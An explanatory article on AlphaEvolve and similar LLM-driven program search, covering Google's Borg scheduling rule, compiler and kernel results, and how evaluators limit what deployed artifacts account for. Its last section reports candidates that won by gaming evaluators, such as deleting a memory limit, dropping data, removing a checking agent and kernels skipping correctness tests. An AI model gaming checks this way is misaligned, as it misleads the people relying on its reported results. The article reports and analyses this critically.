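# Effects of search-selected artifacts once deployed outside the evaluator's model

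## What is a search-selected artifact, and what does its evaluator see?

A search-selected artifact is a piece of code, a rule or a design that a computer found by producing many candidates, scoring each with a separate program called the evaluator, and building on those that scored well. Deployment means putting the winning candidate to work, for example in a data centre, a warehouse or a chip, where it has real effects outside the evaluator.

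In the 1980s, programmers were already using machine search to find faster versions of existing code. Genetic programming evolves populations of programs by mutation and selection. Older evolutionary searches relied on handwritten mutation rules. Large language models have replaced these rules, since a model trained on code can generate a sensible change to a long program.

AlphaEvolve is a well-documented system of this kind. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system, listed a rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres that had been in production for over a year. By May 2026, algorithms optimised by the system were running across critical parts of Google's infrastructure, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Two months later, Google opened the system to all its cloud customers. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone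 on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) quote early users including a warehouse operator, a payments company and a chip maker.

### One search loop, from seed to release

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve, lists three things the user provides to start a run: a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program, and an evaluation function. The initial program, or seed, has to run, but it can be very crude. The user marks the blocks of code that the search may change, and the rest stays fixed as a skeleton connecting those blocks to the evaluator.

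*AlphaEvolve*, the system's technical paper (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), describes the following cycle in most detail. Software draws a "parent" program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration, and assembles a prompt from their code, their scores and any advice the user has written. A language model replies with an edit, giving a passage to find in the parent and a passage to replace it. Applying the edit produces a child program. The evaluator runs the child and returns one or more scores, the child and its scores go into the database, and the cycle starts again. In the 2025 version, two Gemini models wrote the edits, a fast one to produce many of them and a stronger one to contribute occasional better ideas.

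For example, suppose someone wants a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. The obvious search adds or removes one edge at a time. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain that one can instead alter short programs that generate graphs. Each program's score is the number of edges in its graph minus a penalty for every forbidden cycle. Short programs can generate many of the good graphs, so a search over programs can skip many messy, mediocre ones.

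AlphaEvolve's database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best one, because a database that held only the current leader would soon fill with near-copies of it. Google's service keeps the best program for each metric, along with any program that no other beats on every metric, when a customer scores candidates on several metrics. When Novikov and colleagues turned off this accumulation and gave the model the same seed program every time, results got worse on both problems they tried.

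Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* recommends budgets that start at about 100 candidate programs and rise to thousands for hard problems. The payments company Klarna tried nearly 6,000 in three weeks. Selection pressure, which is how strongly a search favours high scores, increases with the number and variety of candidates it tries.

At the end somebody has to choose. The user retrieves the top candidate, or a lower-ranked one if the trade-off between metrics looks better, and builds it into a working system. How much checking happens in between depends on the user. Dmitrii Batkovich of the software company JetBrains told Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius that its engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". That is JetBrains's own practice, and it sits outside the search loop.

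Google supplies the language models, the database and the software that writes the prompts. The customer must design the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. The evaluator also runs on the customer's own machines, which InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) describes as important for companies with code they cannot share. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function. People decide what counts as a good candidate before the search starts, and they can revise that decision between runs.

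### The evaluator's model

The evaluator must give each candidate a numerical score without human involvement. According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, AlphaEvolve cannot search on a problem if a person must judge each solution by hand. The guide offers four ways to compute the score. The evaluator can apply a formula to the candidate's output, time the candidate on real hardware, run it through a simulation or a replay of recorded conditions, or test it on data held back from the search. Human taste can affect the score only through a statistical model. An expert compares pairs of outputs, the user fits the model to the expert's choices, and the fitted model then scores the candidates.

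The evaluator represents only part of the world. That part is the evaluator's model, which consists of the inputs the evaluator feeds to the candidate, the behaviour it simulates (or reproduces on a test machine), the constraints it enforces, and the results it measures.

For example, a bakery might want a better rule for ordering the stops on its van's morning round. Its evaluator replays last spring's orders on a street map with a typical driving time for each street. It rejects any round that overfills the van or overruns the driver's shift, and scores the rest by total driving time. The search finds a rule that saves 25 minutes a day, and the bakery adopts it. The rule can now have effects that the evaluator missed because of any of the four components.

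- **Inputs.** Last spring's orders include no December. When the Christmas orders arrive, the rule produces rounds that nobody ever tested.
- **Simulated behaviour.** Driving times on the map are fixed, so the simulation contains no queue of cars behind a van that has stopped in a narrow lane. The real lane does.
- **Constraints.** No line of the evaluator forbids passing the school gate at half past eight, and the quickest round happens to go that way.
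- **Measured results.** The simulation could easily work out when each customer gets their bread, but the score adds up only the van's minutes. One café now gets its delivery after breakfast, every day.

The last two are easy to fix once somebody notices them, because the bakery only has to add a rule or a term to the score. The fixed driving times are harder to fix, because simulating other people's traffic takes a much bigger program than a street map. To account for December, the bakery only needs the data.

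An evaluator can enforce a constraint by failing any candidate that violates it or by subtracting a penalty from the candidate's score. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends the first approach for correctness, so a wrong or infeasible candidate gets a failing score however fast it is. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests expressing even hard limits as penalties that shrink as a candidate gets closer to obeying them, because "four tests out of five" gives the search more information than a bare failure. This helps the search, but if the user sets a penalty too low, a candidate can win while violating the limit, so the winner needs a strict check before release.

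Google Cloud has described the customer's evaluator as a "ground truth" evaluator. That is almost literally correct for the graph problem, since the edges and the forbidden cycles are all that anyone wanted to know about. Even in mathematics, though, Georgiev and colleagues found the search exploiting evaluators that checked a property such as positivity only approximately, at separate points. "Ground truth" is the wrong phrase for the bakery's evaluator, which contains a few facts about the town that the bakery chose because they were easy to compute and seemed to matter.

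### The safety idea, and the doubt about it

The bakery's way of ordering its stops has also been proposed, in a more ambitious form, as a route to safe AI. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that choose actions for their long-run effects on the world and might settle on plans their makers would hate. Great capability may not require such a system. If search runs in an outer loop and scores candidates on a bounded task, people may get superb schedulers and circuits from a process that takes no account of the wider world. Eric Drexler's proposal to think of AI as services that work "in bounded time with bounded resources", from EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), is one of this kind. The essay *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* argues that a bounded, episodic service no longer optimises over the long term, though it could still be goal-directed.

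In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski separates two things that people call optimisation. A selection process can try any option, gets a score for each, and is judged only on its final output. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows one real path on which every step counts. *Control vs Selection*, a later post on the distinction, illustrates selection with the example of considering a few blueprints and then building only one of the houses. AlphaEvolve's loop is selection in this sense, which is attractive because a rejected candidate uses some computing time but affects nothing else, provided the evaluator runs it in isolation.

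The doubt is that the artifact then leaves the search loop, as when somebody builds the house. The bounds that made the search look safe limited how long the evaluator ran and which facts went into the score, but not how long the artifact would stay in use, how many copies people would make, or what else it would disturb. Anyone living with the artifact can only view the selection process "from outside", which Demski describes as asking how its single output does in the true environment.

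### Three different ways to go wrong

The doubt is reasonable, but as it stands it runs together three things that call for different evidence and different remedies.

One is underperformance, where the artifact falls short on the same quantity that the evaluator measured. The bakery's evaluator estimated that the van would save 25 minutes, but it saves five. This happens because the replay was unrepresentative or because the search found a trick. One of the mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues watched AlphaEvolve define a new kind of list with a different meaning of "length", which raised the score without solving the problem. Underperformance is sometimes expensive, but people can detect it by measuring the same quantity again after release.

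*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* informally defines a side effect as any change in the real world that carrying out a plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. This definition is useful here because it refers to the real world rather than the planner's model of it. It also includes harmless and welcome changes, so showing that a side effect is harmful requires a separate argument. The van may save exactly the 25 minutes predicted and still hold up traffic in the lane every morning. Measuring the time saved again would never reveal this. A rule that performs exactly as predicted can even have worse side effects than one that disappoints, if only because the bakery will keep using it.

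Outcome steering means choosing outputs because of the effects they will have in the world. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for something very close to it. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would behave differently once its actions had different effects on the world. A thermostat on its own fails this test. It responds to the temperature, but if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. The bakery's rule also fails, because it doesn't choose its rounds for their effects. It responds to the day's orders, but if its rounds began to drive customers away, it would produce the same rounds tomorrow.

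The search that produced the rule is a less clear case. It adapts to the evaluator's model, since it would have returned a different rule if the evaluator's map had been different, but it doesn't adapt to the town. An effect that the evaluator leaves out cannot be the reason a candidate wins, though a feature that produces the effect can still win for another reason, as the school-gate route did. Whether the whole arrangement steers the world therefore depends on whether information from the world gets back into the search.

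### Open loops, closed loops and "unbounded"

In an open loop, results after deployment don't influence later selection. The bakery runs its search once and adopts the rule. In a closed loop, those results help to score or propose later candidates. The bakery might feed each week's takings into a new search every Sunday, which would start to favour rounds for their effect on customers, whether or not anyone intended that.

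The term "closed-loop" can be ambiguous because every search loop contains feedback. Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses it for its AlphaEvolve set-up because candidate programs run on the laboratory's supercomputer and their scores return to the search. That feedback all happens before release, so the loop can still be open in the sense that matters for deployment.

People can also close a feedback loop by hand. Bäuerle and colleagues describe an automatic inner search and an outer loop in which experts read the results, notice what they failed to specify, and rewrite the objective. Their 11 mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments in three months, usually running more than one per problem. A company that revises its evaluator after complaints does the same thing, though the mathematicians were responding to the results of the search rather than to a product in use. Relying on human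 judgement makes this loop slower than an automatic one, but it gives someone the chance to object.

"Unbounded" can cause confusion because "bounded" can describe the computing budget, the range of the score, the part of the world the score covers, or the effects of the finished artifact. Bounds on the first three do not imply a bound on the effects. Consequences are unbounded when nothing in the task, the actions available to the artifact, or the setting in which people use it limits their size. In the bakery example, all three limit the consequences. The round ends by noon, the rule can only order the stops, and there is one van in one town. If a software firm sells the same rule to every delivery fleet in the country, most of the limit from the setting disappears, even though the code is unchanged.

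An unbounded effect has no cap, but it may stay trivial forever. Even an artifact with all three caps in place can do serious harm, since one van on one round can run somebody over.

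## How did AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule reach Google's data centres, and what does it leave out?

Google has published the code for the scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for its data centres. The rule is one short function, so anyone can work out by hand which machines it favours and which facts about a machine don't affect the result.

### Borg and stranded resources

Borg is the software that decides which of Google's machines run which programs. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes a system running hundreds of thousands of jobs, from Gmail and web search to batch calculations that finish in seconds. Borg manages machines in groups called cells, and the median cell at the time had about 10,000 machines.

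Whoever submits a job states how much processor capacity (CPU), memory, disk space and other resources it needs. Borg first finds every machine that has enough available resources and meets the job's other requirements, a step called feasibility checking. It then scores those machines and picks one to run the job.

A poor choice in the second step wastes capacity. Suppose a machine has 28 GB of memory free, but other jobs have reserved all its processors. No new job can run there, so the memory sits unused until one of those jobs finishes. Google calls such resources "stranded".

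Borg's engineers had worked on this problem for years before AlphaEvolve. Their first scoring method, which they sometimes called "worst fit", spread jobs across all the machines. This left room for sudden load but split the free space into pieces too small for large jobs. The opposite method, "best fit", fills each machine as tightly as possible, which causes trouble whenever somebody has misjudged what a job needs. By 2015 Borg used a hybrid designed to reduce stranding, and Verma and colleagues found that it packed jobs about 3–5% more efficiently than best fit.

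### The rule, with a worked example

Novikov and colleagues treated scheduling as a bin-packing problem. Ordinary bin packing means fitting items of various sizes into as few bins as possible. Here each machine is a bin with two capacities, CPU and memory, and each job uses some of both. Jobs arrive over time, so Borg has to place each one without information about later jobs.

Let c be the CPU a job requires divided by the CPU free on a machine, and let m be the same ratio for memory. The rule gives the machine this score:

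score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg favours the machine with the highest score, meaning the one closest to zero. The published code confusingly calls c and m "residuals", though they are the shares of the free resources that the job would use, not the shares left over.

Take a job that needs 2 CPUs and 4 GB of memory, and three machines that could run it:

| Free on the machine | c | m | c + m | m/c + c/m | Score | Free afterwards |
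|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 CPUs, 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 2.000 | −3.00 | 2 CPUs, 4 GB |
| 16 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 2.000 | −2.25 | 14 CPUs, 28 GB |
| 2.5 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.925 | 6.556 | −7.48 | 0.5 CPUs, 28 GB |

The second machine scores best and the third scores far worse because the last two terms of the formula compare the job's ratio of memory to CPU with that of the free space. The job needs 2 GB of memory per CPU. The first two machines have 2 GB free per CPU, while the third has 12.8 GB, which is 6.4 times as much. The two terms are a ratio and its inverse, which add up to 2 when the proportions match and to more when they don't. A job that matches the free space leaves the remaining space in the same proportions as before. Placing this job on the third machine would leave half a CPU and 28 GB, and most of that memory would probably be stranded.

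The first two terms measure how much of the free space the job would take, so among machines that match equally well, the rule favours the emptiest. On any machine with room for the job, c + m is at most 2, so a perfectly matched machine never scores below −4, even if the job fills it completely. A machine with a mismatch of more than about 3.7 times scores below −4 however empty it is, so the rule ranks it below any perfectly matched machine with room for the job.

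The formula is crude in that it penalises a placement that would even out a lopsided machine just as it penalises one that would make the machine more lopsided. Suppose a machine has 4 CPUs and 32 GB free, and a job needs 1 CPU and 16 GB. The job would use up some of the excess memory and leave 3 CPUs and 16 GB, a mix that suits ordinary jobs better. The rule still lowers the machine's score because the job would take half the free memory but only a quarter of the free CPUs.

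The formula also contains nothing about which jobs are typical or which are waiting next in the queue. Novikov and colleagues describe it as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity. All of that tailoring happened during selection, when the search kept the formula because it did well on Google's jobs. A company with different jobs and machines would have to test it again.

### From the simulator to the fleet

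An early version of AlphaEvolve started with the rule that Borg was already using and proposed changes to it. The evaluator, a simulator of Google's data centres, tested candidates on historical snapshots of workloads and machine capacity from across the fleet.

Stranding is unusually well suited to simulation because a simulator can estimate it from what jobs have booked, without running any of the programs. Borg's engineers already had a suitable simulator, Fauxmaster, in 2015. Verma and colleagues report that it contained a complete copy of the code for Borg's central controller and could load the saved state of a real cell. Engineers used it to find out how many more jobs of some type would fit, or whether a planned change would evict anything important. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether AlphaEvolve's simulator was based on Fauxmaster.

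They then tested the new rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, to check that it didn't suit only the old snapshots. It beat the production rule on those too, and Google rolled it out to the entire fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

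The scheduling rule lets Google run more tasks on the same computational footprint, according to Novikov and colleagues' announcement of the system. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* describes this as "saving 0.7% of total resources", which could wrongly suggest that Google switched off 0.7% of its machines. The published account describes one search followed by one release, with no results from the fleet going back into selection.

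Google also considered deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. The scheduler's behaviour would then have depended on a large set of numerical weights. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's code performed better, but they give no figures. They also wanted a scheduler that engineers could interpret, debug, predict and deploy easily, because a fault in Borg can affect almost everything Google runs.

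Because the code is readable, an engineer who wonders why a job went to a particular machine can calculate this part of the score by hand, as in the example above. Some omissions are also obvious, since the function's only inputs are a job's CPU and memory needs and a machine's free CPU and memory. But the engineer can't learn from the function whether the missing facts matter, because that depends on the machines and on the rest of Borg.

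### What "correct by construction" covers

Novikov and colleagues call the resulting scheduling decisions "effectively correct by construction" because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found to be available and capable of running the job. The search therefore didn't have to discover which machines could run a job. If someone reversed the formula's sign by mistake, Borg would favour badly matched machines and strand more capacity, but it still wouldn't send a job to a machine that couldn't run it.

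"Correct" here means correct by Borg's own definition of a feasible machine. In the 2015 design, a machine's available resources include those held by lower-priority tasks that Borg is allowed to evict. If the chosen machine doesn't have enough free resources for the new task, Borg kills such tasks, starting with the lowest priority, and puts them back in the queue. A task can ask for a warning first, and Verma and colleagues report that the warning arrived about 80% of the time. Novikov and colleagues don't specify whether "free" in the new rule also counts evictable resources. If it does, a machine that the rule scores as having plenty of free resources may already be full of lower-priority batch work.

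The second limit is that Borg combines the rule with other objectives. In 2015 these included evicting as few tasks as possible, choosing machines that already had the program's files, and spreading tasks out so that they didn't all share a power supply or other point of failure. How much the rule can change scheduling depends on how Borg weighs it against the other objectives.

For one part of Google's fleet, *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes how Borg places virtual machines, the software-defined computers that cloud customers rent. Borg compares physical machines on one objective at a time and moves to the next only to break a tie. Packing comes near the end of the list, so that better packing can't damage anything Google considers more important. If AlphaEvolve's rule has a similar place in the order, it only chooses among machines that tie on every more important objective.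 Novikov and colleagues say only "among other objectives", which would also fit a weighted sum in which a strong packing score could outweigh a modest failure risk.

### What two inputs cannot express

For any given job, the rule scores each machine only on its free CPU and free memory, and leaves out all other differences between machines.

For instance, every copy of a service may end up on the same power supply, so that one fault would take them all down. The rule does not account for this, but Borg's spreading objective is meant to prevent it. Other parts of Borg may therefore cover what the rule omits, so each omission has to be checked against the rest of the system.

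Disk is only partly accounted for. Verma and colleagues list disk space, disk access rate and network ports among the things a task can request, and the feasibility check should reject a machine that has too little of them. But a machine can also run out of disk while it still has plenty of free CPU and memory, which strands them in a way a two-variable rule cannot account for. The packing method that Ling and colleagues describe for virtual machines can include solid-state storage as a third dimension.

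Network load is a more doubtful case. Two programs that exchange a lot of data may do better close together, and a busy link may slow everything that uses it, but the rule has no input for either. In 2015, Verma and colleagues did not name network traffic among the scoring criteria for Borg's scheduler, and the only data the scheduler tried to keep nearby were a program's own installation files. Google may have changed this since, and other systems may manage the traffic after Borg has placed the jobs.

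On electricity, the rule may conflict with Google's preference for keeping some machines empty. Taken alone, it would put a job on an empty machine of the right shape rather than a half-full one. Ling and colleagues give three reasons for keeping machines empty: the largest virtual machines need a whole host, security updates go faster when there are empty hosts to start with, and Google can put idle hosts into a low-power mode. The formula itself doesn't protect empty machines, but a higher-ranking objective might, or most cells may be so full that the conflict seldom arises.

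The rule also treats the CPU and memory that jobs request as what they will use. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) reports that users overestimate what they need in over 90% of cases, and that in certain cases the waste reaches 98% of the requested resource. Google's own figures also show a gap between allocation and use. In a representative cell in 2015, production jobs held about 55% of the allocated memory but accounted for about 85% of the memory in use. A machine that the rule treats as nearly full may therefore be mostly idle, or the reverse. Borg has a separate feature that estimates what jobs really use, but it is unclear whether the rule receives those estimates. The rule also cannot reserve capacity for sudden load.

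The packing score also leaves out how long a job will run, so a job that will finish in ten minutes gets the same score as one that will hold its place for months. Ling and colleagues found that 88% of virtual machines lived for less than an hour, while those that lived longer consumed 98% of the resources, so only a few placements matter for long. Google's solution, described in *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025), is to keep predicting how much longer each virtual machine will run and to use those predictions when placing new ones. In the less invasive version that Google deployed first, Borg consults the predictions one step before the packing score, so the engineers could leave that score unchanged.

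None of this shows that AlphaEvolve's rule has done any harm. An omitted fact has an effect only if the new rule chooses different machines from the old one, those machines differ in the omitted respect, and nothing else in Borg corrects for the difference. Some of that has very likely happened somewhere in a fleet this large. Finding out whether it ever added up to anything noticeable would require measurement.

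### What outsiders can and cannot check

Anyone can check the formula, and the account of how Borg uses it agrees with what Google had published about Borg ten years earlier. The 0.7% figure is harder to assess. Google has not released the simulator, the snapshots, the old rule or the simulator's predicted gain, so nobody outside the company can see how closely the predicted gain matched the measured one. Novikov and colleagues also don't explain how they measured the recovered capacity.

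Workloads and capacity in a data centre change constantly, so it is hard to attribute a change in any measurement to one scheduling policy. Ling and colleagues therefore applied their new policy to only half the machines in some pools. In another pool they switched every machine to the new policy and estimated statistically what would have happened without it. The policy reduced stranded CPU in that pool by 3% (95% confidence interval 0.49% to 5.5%). An effect of 0.7% would have been too small to distinguish from noise in that one pool. Google could detect it by averaging over the whole fleet, and probably did, but it reported the figure without an interval.

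Google measures stranding for virtual machines partly by simulation. It takes a representative mix of virtual machines, simulates adding them until no more fit, and counts the leftover resources as stranded. If Novikov and colleagues measured their 0.7% in a similar way, the check after release used real machines but kept some of the evaluator's assumptions about which jobs would arrive. In any case, the check measured the quantity that the search had optimised, so it provides good evidence that the rule did not underperform but very little evidence about its effects on network traffic, evictions or power.

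An average can also hide cases where the new rule does worse than the old one. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for admitting requests to a batch on a graphics processor, and selected the rules by their average improvement over first come, first served. On days of Microsoft Azure traffic that the search had not used, the selected rules were about 30% better on average but worse on 7.5% of the request streams. They rejected small requests to leave room for better ones, so when a stream ended early, part of the batch stayed empty.

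The same researchers also tested the packing of virtual machines, which is much closer to Borg's task. There, rules selected for their average still beat the baseline across the worst 5% of cases, though by less than rules selected with those cases in mind. Google has published only the fleet-wide average for its data centres. The admission results are a good reason to want figures for each cell, but they are only weak evidence that many cells did worse under AlphaEvolve's rule.

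Later announcements have added nothing on this point. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reviewed a year of AlphaEvolve's results and listed newer uses inside Google, including chip design, caching and database storage, but did not mention the scheduling rule. Two months later, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius gave a similar list that also left out the rule. Both announcements promoted recent successes, so the omission is poor evidence that Google has withdrawn the rule. Google may still use it to place jobs, or may have replaced it.

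## Do scores earned in search hold up outside it?

Google's scheduling rule, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources, is one of several search results that Google and Meta have put into production. Researchers have also tried some results on programs that the search never used. Others have read the code of winning candidates and found that a few had won by misusing the evaluator.

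### What companies report from production

In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had improved Spanner, one of Google's main databases. Databases like Spanner write new data to sorted files and later merge small files into larger ones. Every merge copies data already on the disk, so saving one kilobyte can cause several kilobytes of writing. AlphaEvolve refined the rules for these merges, and the ratio of data written to data submitted fell by 20%.

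A rule can also lower that ratio by merging less often. The database then has more files to search on each read and keeps outdated copies longer. Google's evaluator may well have scored read speed and disk space too, but the announcement gives only the figure for writing.

Another result is a circuit for the next generation of TPUs, the chips that Google designs for AI. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, calls it "counterintuitive yet efficient" and says Google has built it into the silicon, but he gives no measurement. Checking the circuit before release matters more than checking the Spanner database rule, because Google can replace the rule with a software update but can't change a chip after making it.

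Grid operators must decide how much each generator should produce so that supply meets demand cheaply and no line carries too much power. Google trained a neural network to propose answers, and AlphaEvolve helped raise the share that satisfy every constraint from 14% to over 88%. At 88%, roughly one answer in eight would still need repair before anyone could use it. Google doesn't report that any grid has run on the network's answers. In *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*, Kohli and Vahdat claim only a potential to stabilise grids "in simulations".

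When Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, some early users reported results that were closer to real use than others. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, the warehouse operator FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4%, saving its staff over 15,000 km of travel. Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, improved its forecasts by more than 22%, though this was in early testing on benchmark data. The chip maker Infineon reported only that its first experiments were promising.

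Meta reports larger gains from a search for kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one step of an AI model, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a particular type of chip. Meta needs thousands of them because each new chip or model requires different ones. *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes a system that tries hundreds of versions of a kernel, checks their output against a reference program and measures their speed. With the resulting kernels, one of Meta's advertising models handled over 60% more work on the same NVIDIA chips, and another trained over 25% faster on Meta-designed chips. The 60% gain is over a model that already used highly optimised kernels, including some from NVIDIA's libraries.

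Speedups for whole models are more informative than speedups for single kernels. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speedups of up to 17 times over standard code, but if a kernel accounts for a tenth of a model's running time, making it 17 times faster shortens the total by only about 9%.

A kernel can also be more useful than its speed suggests. Meta's advertising models put raw data through more than 200 kinds of preparatory operation. If a chip has no kernel for one of them, Meta has to prepare the data on separate servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to a process that must finish in under 100. Even a mediocre kernel for the missing operation removes that delay. An evaluator that times the kernel by itself doesn't measure this benefit, so engineers have to know about it already to request the kernel.

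Meta requires a new kernel to reproduce the reference program's output bit for bit. If the outputs are identical, the model should rank the same advertisements in the same order, however strange the kernel's code is. The team found no errors in a broad test of 160 standard operations on three types of chip, but the check covers only the inputs that Meta tried.

### Compiler rules on unfamiliar programs

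Companies release a rule where they expect it to work, so trying it on programs that played no part in the search is a harder test. Google has done this with rules for compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions.

Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Magellan*, used AlphaEvolve to rewrite part of the LLVM compiler. Their main target was the rule for deciding which function calls to inline, or replace with a copy of the function's code. Copies take up space, but if a program calls a function only once, the compiler can inline it and delete the original. For each candidate rule, the evaluator rebuilt the compiler, compiled one of Google's search applications and measured the size of the result. LLVM checks that inlining a call is legal before it applies the rule, so a bad rule can make a program larger or slower but not incorrect.

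The search began with a rule that never inlined anything. After a day and a half, it had found one that made the application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's standard rule did. Chen and colleagues then tested their best rule on versions of the application from four consecutive months, and the saving stayed between 5.75% and 5.95%. Across more than ten production programs, the saving averaged 8.79%, slightly better than the 8.52% from the neural network Google was using for the same decision. Novikov and colleagues were probably referring to this work when they said that new compiler strategies had shrunk software by nearly 9%.

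This rule transferred well partly because size can be measured exactly, so a candidate can't win through a lucky reading. Much of the rule also depends on facts that hold for most programs, such as the benefit of inlining a function that has only one caller. But the evaluator scored only size, and inlining also affects speed. The winning rule is about 15 times shorter than LLVM's, and Chen and colleagues warn that a rule for both size and speed might not stay so short.

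Speed was much harder to improve. The search again started from a rule that never inlines, and after 60 rounds its best rule still produced code 2.4% slower than LLVM's standard rule did. A search with a newer language model also failed to beat the standard rule in 100 rounds, which took about a week. It succeeded only when Chen and colleagues seeded it with the best rule from the first attempt, and the gain was then 0.61%. They measured that gain on the program that had guided the search, so it is weak evidence about speed on any other program.

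*AI-PROPELLER* (Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a rule that transferred to some programs and failed on another. It applies the same method to code layout, the order in which a program's instructions sit in memory. A processor keeps recently used instructions in a small, fast store and takes longer to fetch any others, so a program can run faster when code that is used together is stored close together. Current tools rearrange the code inside each function. The new rule can also split functions and place part of one beside part of another.

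The search used 100 modules of Clang, a compiler for C and related languages, and took 2.7 days. The expected gains were so small that random variation in speed could have hidden them. Mamatha Ananda and colleagues therefore switched off the processor features that make speed vary, fixed the clock speed at 75% of its maximum, and ran every candidate ten times. Repeated runs then differed by only 0.02% to 0.04%.

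The rule carried over to the full build of Clang, with about 3,000 modules, where it was 1.6% faster than the best existing method. It also sped up the data stores LevelDB and Redis, but made no difference on Google Search. The researchers then trained a separate policy on a Search workload, which gained 0.23% over the layout method Google had in production.

Their account of the Search experiment suggests that the separate policy kept the code of the Clang rule and changed only its three numerical settings:

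| Setting | Earlier method | Clang | Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence of code blocks that the rule may split | 0 | 213 | 53 |
| Greatest forward distance at which a link between two blocks counts | 1,024 bytes | 3,059 bytes | 2,074 bytes |
| Greatest backward distance | 680 bytes | 1,159 bytes | 1,423 bytes |

If so, mixing pieces of different functions was useful for Search too, but the settings that suited a compiler did not suit Search. Google's confidentiality rules limited the measurements that Mamatha Ananda and colleagues could collect on Search, so they report only the overall gain, which doesn't explain the difference.

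This failure was harmless because code layout affects a program's speed, not its results, and because the researchers measured Search before relying on the rule. A company that had seen the results for Clang, LevelDB and Redis might reasonably have skipped that test. It would then have released a rule that did nothing and counted it as an improvement.

### How narrow can the test data be?

One obvious explanation for failed transfer is that the evaluator used too few kinds of input. Two papers from the University of California, Berkeley make this claim about cloud computing. Cloud companies rent out spare machines cheaply but can take them back at any moment, and the task was to finish a job before its deadline while using these machines as much as possible. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) say that when they scored scheduling rules on a single pattern of machine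 availability, the highest-scoring rules did worse on other patterns. They repeat the claim in a longer follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025).

The cited experiment doesn't support this very well. It compares a search that used 3% of the training data with one that used all of it. The follow-up describes the two sets of results as similar in shape, with the three compared methods in the same order both times. Since 3% of the data can include several patterns, a search on only one might still do badly. But the published comparison looks more like evidence that a small sample was enough.

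A more persuasive experiment by Cheng and colleagues varied how much the language model learned about each candidate's results on the same cloud task. With only the overall cost, the search reduced costs by 7.7%. With details of the five worst cases, it reduced them by 13.0%, and with a full breakdown of every case, by 10.2%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction with the full breakdown to overfitting, meaning that the model tailored its code to particular cases. That is plausible, though a long and cluttered prompt could have had the same effect.

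### High scores without good solutions

The Berkeley researchers also used a language model to classify the failures in 420 records of their searches. About a third of the failures were candidates that wouldn't run or used up their resources, roughly half were searches that got stuck or wandered, and the remaining sixth or so were candidates that ran but were flawed. These proportions are rough because they depend on the model's judgement. The last group matters most for deployment, because a program that won't run gets no score and a stuck search has nothing new to release. Cheng and colleagues count in this group candidates that ignored a constraint, were tailored to the test data or exploited a loophole in the evaluator.

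The follow-up paper describes some of the loopholes. In one task, the search had to distribute an AI model's many sub-networks, called experts, across several processors so that all the processors were equally busy. One candidate achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts a weight of zero, so the researchers had to add a rule that every expert must have at least one working copy.

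In another task, the search had to find cheap routes for copying data to several cloud regions, and one candidate cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data. In a third, a candidate deleted the variable that held a processor's memory limit, caught the resulting error and kept running. These two cheats occurred when the language model could rewrite the whole file. A candidate can't delete the memory limit if it sits outside the marked blocks that a search may edit, as in AlphaEvolve's usual arrangement.

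Cheng and colleagues also give one example in which a separate test measured the damage from a loophole. The search was improving a team of language-model agents that write software together. It scored each team as 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of coordination and checking failures the evaluator found in the team's work. On a separate set of programming tasks, the original team succeeded 40% of the time, and two searches raised this to 47% and 53%. A third search could also change the number and types of agents. It removed the agent that checked the others' work, which eliminated checking failures, but the success rate on the separate tasks fell to 30%.

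The AI CUDA Engineer is a more public case. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced it in February 2025 as a system that automatically writes kernels for NVIDIA chips, with typical speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers quickly tried the published kernels and found that some gave wrong answers. One person measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a large gain. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory-handling flaw in the test program that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company tightened its tests and said it would revise its paper.

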